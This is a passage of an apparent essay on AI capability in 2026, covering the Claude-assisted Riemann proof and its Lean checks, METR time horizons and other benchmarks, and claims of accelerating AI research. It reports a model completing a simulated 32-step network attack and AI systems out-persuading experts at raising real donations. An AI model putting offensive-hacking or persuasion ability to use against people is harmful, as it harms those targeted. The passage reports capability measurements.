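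3. A function of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, if a zero of order $m$ counts as $m$ zeros. Therefore $N \le D/m$, and the limit gets tighter as $m$ grows relative to $D$.

The second step has no obvious counterpart for the integers, since it would mean something like differentiating whole numbers. Alpöge writes that he started the two of them on combining two ideas from a simplified setting and guided the work to the right analogous situation. This led them to try chaining theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates some of the missing multiplicity. Claude suggested using a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts for a weighted count of primes up to $X$, or about a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge says this suggestion would astonish other mathematicians the most, and that tens of Claude's other suggestions left him in awe.

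He also writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics. When he announced the proof, he did not yet understand large parts of it.

This account is unusually candid, but it is one participant's recollection. Claude compiled the timeline in the note, and Alpöge admits that he partly paraphrases Claude's summaries where the mathematics is beyond him. Nobody has published the full record of their conversations, so outsiders can't check who first had which idea.

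The cleanest test would be to give Claude the same problem without Alpöge. In a loosely similar case in August, Anthropic said that a Claude model it hadn't yet released had strengthened an old theorem connected with the hypothesis. The company didn't expect those methods to lead to a proof, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge's guidance or a better model may have made the difference in the autumn.

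The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and the AI model to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. Alpöge had prepared for this problem since he was a student. He had also worked with AI on several other major results that year, including a counterexample to the 1939 Jacobian conjecture. If an average mathematician could have done as much with the same model, these results would probably be spread over more people.

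### What the Lean checks establish

A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the 17-million-line proof, based on four checks.

1. **The statement is right.** The Mathlib library already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's files without errors and got the same exported proof.
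3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the Mathlib statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it exactly.
4. **Every step is valid.** Several independently written proof checkers accepted the exported proof. Two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound. The checkers ran on an inert copy, so malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered.

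The core of Lean is the kernel, a small piece of code that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and the steps before it. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that different programmers have written versions of the kernel in different languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to be in the others. The kernel also works nothing like Claude, so one language model isn't checking another's work.

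The first and third checks are easy to overlook but matter as much as the fourth. If someone defined "nontrivial zero" so that no number qualified, the sentence "all nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2" would be true and Lean would accept a proof of it, but the proof would be worthless. CzechCrunch's *Geniální matematik to udělal znovu* reports that people had recently found problems of this general kind, such as non-standard assumptions, in some of OpenAI's Lean proofs.

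The mathematician Michael Rubinstein did his own checks at the University of Waterloo. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A separate kernel checked almost 1.5 million declarations and found no errors. His checks also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis, while the communities' statement certified only the original.

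The proof could be wrong now only if several independent programs shared a flaw, or if a definition that many experts have read contained a mistake. Either is very unlikely. But a Lean check can't show who had the ideas, whether the proof contains new mathematics that is useful elsewhere, or why the hypothesis is true.

### Shorter proofs and readable ones

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic, and Claude posted two shorter proofs of the same theorems. One has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be readable. The other has about 76,000 lines, roughly 1/220 of the original length, and six kernels accepted it the next day. The original 17 million lines are therefore a poor measure of how hard the problem is. Alpöge acknowledged that they contain many unnecessary developments, according to Techno-Science (2026).

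Alpöge's note mentions a written version of more than 250,000 pages, which several news outlets reported as the proof's real length. According to the same article, he apologised on 23 November and said he had been joking.

Readable accounts have come more slowly. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. But it only reduces that inequality to thirteen further hypotheses and proves none of them outright.

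Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note on 2 December that explains how an inequality of this kind implies the hypothesis. According to MeteoWeb, she takes a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on. She multiplies the value at $j^4$ by $4j^3$, which is roughly the distance to the next fourth power, so the sampled total approximates a total over all numbers. A zero with a real part other than 1/2 would make this total swing upwards far enough to break the bound, so if the bound holds, no such zero exists. Holtz leaves the hardest part, proving that the bound holds, to the Lean code. She wrote the note with help from ChatGPT.

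A team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević claims to have produced the first written account of the whole proof. In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, Slijepčević says the summaries that appeared within a day covered only the top 15 to 20 percent of the proof. Several dozen AI agents took four days and hundreds of prompts from mathematicians to work through the key construction, a tower of theta lifts. He thinks a professional mathematician could now check the entire argument, but would probably need several years.

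James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, said that no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, as reported in International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Eugenia Cheng, quoted in The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, compares the proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest, a great achievement in helicopter technology but not in mountaineering.

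Her comparison depends on whether the task was to establish that the hypothesis is true or to explain why it is true in a way that other mathematicians can use. Alpöge and Claude have established that it is true, and nobody else has, unless a rival proof turns out to be right. The explanation is unfinished, and people are doing much of that work with several companies' models.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, hasn't decided whether to pay. Its rules require publication in a peer-reviewed outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a refusal wouldn't necessarily mean the proof is wrong. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

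### Whether humans could have done it

Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP, "I don't think any human was about to find this" (*Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle*, The Straits Times, 2026). But on the same day Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released a draft proof of about 900 pages that he had been working on for almost 12 years without AI. It takes a completely different approach.

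Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, called the draft credible and without major gaps, while ČT24's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy od AI je správný, věří matematik řešení „svatého grálu“* reports that experts are fairly sceptical. Masullo said that it was not ready to submit for publication. Mathematicians are still working through it, and there is no Lean version to settle whether the proof is correct.

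If Masullo is right, one person working alone could prove the hypothesis, so the problem wasn't beyond the best humans. Using Claude would then mainly have made the work faster, by a factor of about a hundred (six weeks instead of 12 years). Even that factor would overstate the gain, because it leaves out the years Alpöge spent preparing. If Masullo is wrong, there is still no human-only proof after 167 years, and the case for greater machine depth is much stronger.

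### Navier–Stokes and the dispute over credit

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the Clay Institute's million-dollar problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth. OpenAI's answer was that it can "blow up", meaning that some quantity, such as its speed, becomes infinite in a finite time.

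The proof uses forcing, an outside force acting on the fluid. The institute's wording of the problem permits this, but many experts have in mind a fluid without one. Scientific American concludes that the problem as written is solved, although some mathematicians may call the forcing a loophole, and it isn't clear that the method could work without it. Mathematicians are also less sure of this proof than of the Riemann one, according to a BBC report summarised in Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

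The human contribution is harder to separate here than in the Riemann case. Alpöge had been working on the problem with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, using both Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. OpenAI said it took up the problem after hearing that rival researchers were close to a solution. Buckmaster said the company reached its answer by the same route he and Alpöge were following. Some people alleged that OpenAI had used unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. Buckmaster insists that the key ideas belong to two other mathematicians, Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba.

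Whoever is right about the allegation, people had already supplied the central ideas, and others were close to finishing, although they were also using AI tools. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) noted that OpenAI's own paper acknowledged the work as a joint product of mathematicians and AI models. The work is good evidence that such teams can solve problems at the very top of the field, but much weaker evidence that a model can do so from scratch.

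Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that on 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's. Almost nobody noticed, because the Riemann proof came out the same day.

### The attempts that fail

Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* counts hundreds of long-standing open problems solved with AI since September. Companies have no reason to announce failures, so the number of problems they tried and failed to solve is unknown.

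Epoch AI, a research organisation, has a benchmark that also counts failures. Its FrontierMath Erdős set has 68 problems and is named after Paul Erdős, a mathematician who left hundreds of open questions. In a run with a fixed budget, AI solved 2 of them, or about 3%. A human specialist given the same budget might well have solved none, so the low score doesn't mean that AI is worse than people. But it does show that the solutions reported in the news are a misleading guide to a system's reliability.

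The size of the budget also matters. OpenAI reportedly used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on Navier–Stokes, and Globes reports an estimate that AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on computing for such problems. A mathematician who earns $200,000 a year would cost $10 million over fifty years, so at the upper end a company may be spending more on a few problems than a mathematician's whole career would cost. That money buys a very large team working very quickly, which in Bostrom's terms is speed and collective superintelligence as much as quality superintelligence.

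The best results are still deep. Thousands of mathematicians had far more time than Claude did, and their salaries came to far more than any company's computing bill. On 6 October, OpenAI also announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that mathematicians saw as a stepping stone to the full hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said he had never expected to see even that proved in his lifetime. He found many familiar ideas in it that others hadn't had the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine. The full Riemann proof looked completely different to him at first glance.

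### Programming, forecasting and persuasion

Programming contests allow a much more direct comparison, because people and machines get the same problems and time limit. At the 2025 World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), 139 university teams of three students had five hours to solve 12 problems. OpenAI reported that its system solved all 12 under contest rules, while the best human team solved 11. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, including one that no student team solved.

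OpenAI's system combined GPT-5, which solved 11 of the problems, with an experimental model that solved the hardest one on its ninth submission. Both models were general-purpose and had no help during the contest. The conditions weren't entirely equal, since each student team shares a single computer and the AI systems ran in data centres. The human competitors were top students, and some professional programmers may be stronger. OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems, one more than the winning student team, so the contest couldn't have shown a larger lead.

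Forecasting tournaments ask people to put probabilities on future events, such as whether a government will fall by June. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. In the Metaculus Cup that summer, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth, ahead of most human entrants but behind the best.

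According to these results, AI forecasters were still below the best humans in 2025. The gap was small and models have improved a lot since then, so it may have closed. Any lead AI could gain may also be small, because some events are close to unpredictable for anyone.

Persuasion is the best example of a lead outside mathematics and code. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems persuaded people more effectively than debate champions did. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money, which are more convincing evidence than changes in what people tell a researcher they believe.

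A lead over a group of experts doesn't by itself prove that a system is superhuman, since the best persuader alive may be far better than the group's average. But an advantage of nearly three to one over professionals is large, and it weakens the idea that general-purpose systems can exceed experts only where a computer can check the answer. No program can check a fundraising appeal the way Lean checks a mathematical proof, but the donations an appeal brings in can be counted quickly, and developers could use that count to improve a system much as they use the score in a game.

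### Whether intelligence is still the bottleneck

Alexandr Wang drew the broadest conclusion from the Riemann proof, that AI now lacks only know-how, plumbing and experimentation. Raj (2026) reports in *Superintelligence is arriving* that Wang's argument starts in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model began to solve the hardest questions in the AIME mathematics competition. Wang thinks these questions demand more ability than most engineers and business professionals need in their daily work. Yet the models of the time couldn't do that work because they lacked specialised knowledge, context and practical execution. Over the next two years, developers supplied enough of these to produce large advances in coding, cybersecurity and agents.

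Wang expects the same to happen at a higher level. He writes that most researchers would agree that AI research is much less demanding than solving the Riemann hypothesis. He concludes that models will be able to automate AI research and become "clearly superhuman at improving themselves", and will greatly speed up research in biology, economics and weapons.

Others share at least part of his premise. According to Globes, Bridson thinks people should stop underestimating AI's raw intellectual ability compared with their own. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Kit Yates expects that people will look back on the proof as the moment they realised AI had overtaken them in perhaps the hardest kind of thinking.

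Know-how and experimentation are part of performance. A brilliant graduate who has never operated on anyone isn't a great surgeon, and a system that lacks the specialised knowledge for a task has less depth at it, whatever the reason. Wang concedes this when he lists the gaps that remain before models "greatly surpass humanity in every field". His claim is therefore a forecast that these gaps will close soon.

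His evidence for the forecast is better than his critics sometimes admit, since the gaps in coding and cybersecurity did narrow quickly after 2024. But in these fields a program can check an attempt within seconds. Yann LeCun wrote that progress in areas with automatic evaluation does not carry over to tasks that need real-world experiments, as Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) reports. The persuasion results suggest that LeCun's limit is slightly too strict, since those systems had to succeed with real people. His point is much stronger for tasks where each trial takes months or years.

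Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight years to test. A system that designed it instantly would shorten the project by only 20%. It could save much more if it also chose better drugs, because most of the cost of testing goes into candidates that fail. No one knows how much better it could choose, and finding out would require trials. The AI companies seem to accept that they need more than a capable model. Anthropic has set up its own biology laboratory, and in October OpenAI bought Orchestra Bio, a start-up whose AI agents manage drug development.

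AI research lies between mathematics and medicine. Its experiments run on computers, and many finish within days, but no program can tell which questions are worth asking or whether a finding is important. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had trouble with this kind of judgement, and they ran on models from before the autumn. Repeating the study with the version of Claude that worked on the Riemann hypothesis would be a fairly cheap test of Wang's claim and would not take ten years.

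## How fast performance is rising

Few tests can track the progress of general-purpose models for long. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes, models usually learn to ace a benchmark quickly, and researchers then replace it with a harder one whose scores aren't comparable. A few organisations have built data series that cover several generations of models. The best known comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

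### METR's time horizon

Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon, which expresses what a model can do as a length of human working time. Measuring it takes three steps:

1. Time people with relevant expertise on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take seconds and the longest take a working day or more.
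2. Run each model several times on every task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives the number as about eight.
3. Fit a logistic curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

If $t$ is the human time for a task, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with length, the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

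At $t = h$ the chance is one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the 50% horizon is at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon is about 4 hours. If the horizons were exactly 16 and 4 hours, $\beta$ would be 1, and each doubling of task length would halve the odds of success. The model would then complete 67% of 8-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 99% only on tasks of about 10 minutes or less. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

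METR times contractors who have about five years of relevant experience on average. They are new to each project, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Somebody who already knew the code would often be much faster. The time horizon therefore measures how far models have caught up with competent professionals. It doesn't increase when a model finishes a task faster than they do or produces better work than the task requires.

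| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
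| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The figures up to Claude Opus 4.5 are from January 2026. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, so its current values differ somewhat.

### Competing doubling times

METR (2026) found that the horizon doubled every 196 days on the trend since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates would multiply the horizon by about 4, 7 and 17, respectively.

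The estimated doubling time depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the starting date. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although neither model had changed. As a result, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

Equal multiples of the time a task takes humans also aren't equal steps in difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

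The best models crossed this easy stretch between March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and December 2024, when OpenAI's o1 could do 40-minute tasks. Trends that start in 2023 or 2024 include at least part of this stretch, so they probably overstate the pace after it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past it, at 60 minutes. Nine months later, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes, which is 2.4 doublings at about 3.7 months each. This is slower than one doubling every 89 days (2.9 months) but much faster than one every 196 days (6.4 months).

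### Why METR distrusts values above 16 hours

METR can estimate a model's horizon only if its task set includes some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that this left METR without a good upper bound, so the apparent acceleration in early 2026 could have been a statistical artefact.

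METR had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more. It had timed people on five of them and estimated the times for the other 26. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't take the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 literally (Cotra, 2026).

Errors in METR's human times matter most if they grow with task length. If the times were double the true values for every task, all the horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would still be correct. If the times were right for short tasks but double the true values for the longest ones, the newest models' horizons would include a doubling that never happened.

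This distinction helps answer a complaint in *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people. An unusually fast group of testers would shift the horizons without necessarily changing the trend. Witkin's other main complaint, that the tasks are unrealistic, is harder to answer, because a computer scores all of them, none requires working with other agents, and very few penalize mistakes.

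On 20 November 2026, METR published new results that include much longer and more open-ended tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

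Faisal presents this as a continuation of an original trend of doubling every four months, but the original doubling time was seven months. The new figure does fit the more recent data. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 11-fold in the 13 months between GPT-5 and Astra, or one doubling every 3.7 months. This comparison is rough because the two values come from different sets of tasks. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40, so progress was near the top of the range she expected.

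### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. It assumes that a model with capability $C_m$ gets an expected score on benchmark $b$ of

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ determines how sharply scores rise with capability. Epoch finds the values that best fit all the available scores at once. The method resembles an Elo system in which models play against tests. Two models that never took the same test can still get comparable ratings, as long as other models link their tests together.

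Epoch scaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The zero point is arbitrary, as it is for Elo ratings, so only differences between scores are meaningful. It would be wrong to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

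These figures agree closely with METR's. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. The horizon would then double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year, and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points. The rule comes from models that METR had already measured, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

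The ECI covers more subjects than METR's tasks do, but it doesn't measure breadth in the sense of how many tasks a model can do at a fixed standard. A large gain in mathematics can make up for a lack of progress elsewhere. The ECI doesn't measure depth relative to people either, because it compares models only with each other and no point on the scale represents human level.

### Hacking tasks at the UK institute

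The UK's AI Security Institute times people on cybersecurity tasks, much as METR does. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling about every eight months. By May 2026, newer models were ahead of that trend.

The institute also runs a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, starting with reconnaissance and ending with control of the whole network. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. This is a harder test than 32 separate exercises, because failing one step can block all the later ones. A model that succeeded at each step 96% of the time and couldn't retry would finish 27% of its attempts. The simulation is easier than a real attack in one important way, since nobody is defending the network.

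### Success on real research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents complete research tasks that its employees give them. Success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

Fitting METR's type of curve to these numbers gives a rough time horizon, assuming the two groups of tasks average three and six hours.

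| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | About 55 minutes | About 2.4 hours |
| 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 17 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's pace, while the 80% horizon barely grew. That 80% estimate is less certain because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours, but it is close to Naam's. Naam puts the 80% horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI's research tasks and about 9 minutes for similar work at Google, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's data implied.

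One possible explanation is that some real tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length. If 15% of requests are too vague for anyone to carry out, no model can succeed more than 85% of the time, even on five-minute tasks. Improvements would then show up mainly on longer tasks, and the 80% horizon would stay short. Employees may also have given the agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

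Naam calculates that benchmark-based estimates of the 80% horizon are 33 times OpenAI's real figure and 41 times Google's. Part of the gap comes from the choice of humans for comparison, because an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times faster than METR's contractors. Adjusting for this still leaves at least a threefold or fourfold gap. His argument that the METR chart is misleading about current research work is therefore fairly strong. It gives weaker support to the claim that progress is slow, because success on the longer tasks nearly tripled in seven months.

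Results on METR's own open-ended tasks are similar. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. These ratings show improvement, but two verbal grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time.

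### Whether progress sped up again in 2026

Progress on METR's tasks has clearly been faster since 2024 than before. Even the estimate that excludes the easy stretch, a doubling time of 3.7 months, is much shorter than the long-run 6.4 months. It is less clear whether progress sped up again in 2026.

The main evidence for an acceleration comes from Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that, by October 2026, its models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range of plausible values as 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that this index has been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to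 2.8). METR attributes most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says the assessment "is missing too much".

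METR lists reasons the figure could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to the normal pace look like acceleration.

The data also depend on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no lasting change of pace, but argues that the internal models rule this out. Naam objects that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. For example, if the leading models improve by 14 points in a year, a company that closes an 8-point gap that year improves by 22 points, more than one and a half times as fast, without any acceleration at the frontier.

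Progress looks much steadier in OpenAI's figures. Its rate of 16.4 points a year is only 17% above Epoch's 14, whereas Anthropic's speed-up is 90%. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months in November also roughly matches the pace from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025.

But another OpenAI series shows a sharp change. Before a language model learns to follow instructions or reason through problems, developers train it to predict text. Perplexity measures how well it does this on text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th of $N$ pieces of text, its perplexity is

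$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz reports little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart, but a huge improvement by GPT-6.2.

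The flat part shows how incomplete the measure is. GPT-5.2 had a time horizon of about six hours, roughly 100 times GPT-4's, so most of the gain must have come from later stages of training. The recent improvement could mean developers are making faster progress at both stages. It could also be partly an artefact, as the researcher Toby Ord suspects. OpenAI tested on a small amount of text, and scores aren't directly comparable between models that divide text differently.

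Overall, the public evidence fits a roughly steady exponential since early 2025 better than a pace that doubled in 2026. The evidence that the pace doubled comes from one company's unreleased models. The claim could still be right, because those models would be the first to show a faster pace.

### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, and

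$$\log_2\frac{2000}{16} \approx 7$$

so the horizon would have to double seven times. The table starts the count in May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart.

| Time per doubling | Time for seven doublings | Date of a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | About 20 months | January 2028 |
| 4 months | 28 months | September 2028 |
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | About 45 months | Early 2030 |

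A starting point of 40 hours in September 2026 and a doubling every 3.6 months would instead give a date of about May 2028. This simple extrapolation assumes that the growth continues through task lengths nobody has tested.

A one-year horizon would also mean less than it seems to. METR's tasks are mostly software, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Models would also still fail half their attempts at one-year tasks. Reaching one year at 80% reliability would take nine doublings from 4 hours, instead of seven, which adds eight months if each doubling takes four months. Starting from the 16 minutes Naam finds for real research at OpenAI, it would take almost 13 doublings, or more than four years at the same pace.

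The 50% figure is an average across tasks, and a model's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a one-year horizon might reliably complete some year-long projects and consistently fail at others.

An AI that could do a person's year-long project wouldn't necessarily be superhuman. It would match one professional who started the project with no background knowledge. The best person in the field might finish the same project in two months, or produce something much better in a year. METR counts only work that people can't easily split into independent parts, such as a thousand two-hour jobs, so success requires building on earlier results and recovering from mistakes.

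### Where the measurements stop

METR's difficulty measuring above 16 hours is an example of benchmark saturation, which occurs when the best models can do nearly everything on a test. On the logistic curve behind the ECI, going from 97% to 99% is about as big an improvement as going from 50% to 75%, because both roughly triple the ratio of successes to failures. Percentage scores can therefore flatten while the models keep improving at the same rate.

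Adding harder tasks solves this for a while, but measuring time horizons this way becomes extremely expensive. At $100 an hour, timing one person on one 2,000-hour task would cost $200,000 and take a year. Twenty such tasks with three people each would cost $12 million, and models would have improved by the time the people finished. Researchers will probably rely more and more on estimated times for these long tasks, where the estimates matter most.

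| Series | Unit | Comparison | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Hours of skilled human work | Professionals new to the task | Tasks become too long to time |
| Epoch's index | Points | Other models | Runs out of tests that models fail |
| UK network attack | Steps completed | A fixed scenario | Stops at 32 steps |
| OpenAI's perplexity | Accuracy of text prediction | Other models | Text is partly unpredictable |
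| METR's judgment tasks | Ratings | People's work | Raters must recognise better work |

Most of these series show models approaching human performance or overtaking one another. In chess, researchers can follow Elo ratings from beginner level to far beyond the best human, but they can't do this with any of these series. The index and perplexity can keep improving after models surpass people, but neither has a mark for human level that would show when this happens or how far ahead the models are.

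### A human standard that moves

People increasingly work with AI, so the human baseline is changing too. Suppose a task takes a programmer 40 hours alone and 10 hours with AI. A model with a 40-hour horizon relative to unaided programmers would then have a 10-hour horizon relative to programmers who use AI. The difference is two doublings, or about seven months of progress at the November pace.

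Estimates of how much AI speeds up people's work vary widely. In informal polls, Anthropic employees put their productivity with the company's best internal model at about 12 times what it would be without AI. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because the staff gave quick answers and a speedup for individuals doesn't mean an equal speedup for the company.

Unaided people are the better standard for measuring how fast machines improve because they keep the comparison fixed, as Genewein and colleagues' limit to the tools of 2010 does. Comparing an AI working alone with a person who also has AI instead tests whether the person still contributes anything. People apparently do at OpenAI, where most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from humans, according to company specialists. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских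 задач* reports that one of these specialists claimed to be better than the models at telling which ideas deserve attention, but wasn't at all sure that this would last.

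## What could carry performance far beyond human level

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. Developers could scale up computing power, models and data; discover new methods; organise many AI agents into groups; or use AI to speed up AI research. These routes can run in parallel, and progress on one often helps the others. All four benefit from AI being software, which gains from better computers in ways that a brain can't.

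### What digital systems gain from more computing power

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital systems that grow with computing power. Some raise depth, meaning the system does a given task better, while others mainly add workers. The last column of this table shows which effect each one has.

| Advantage | What it allows | Effect on depth at one task |
|---|---|---|
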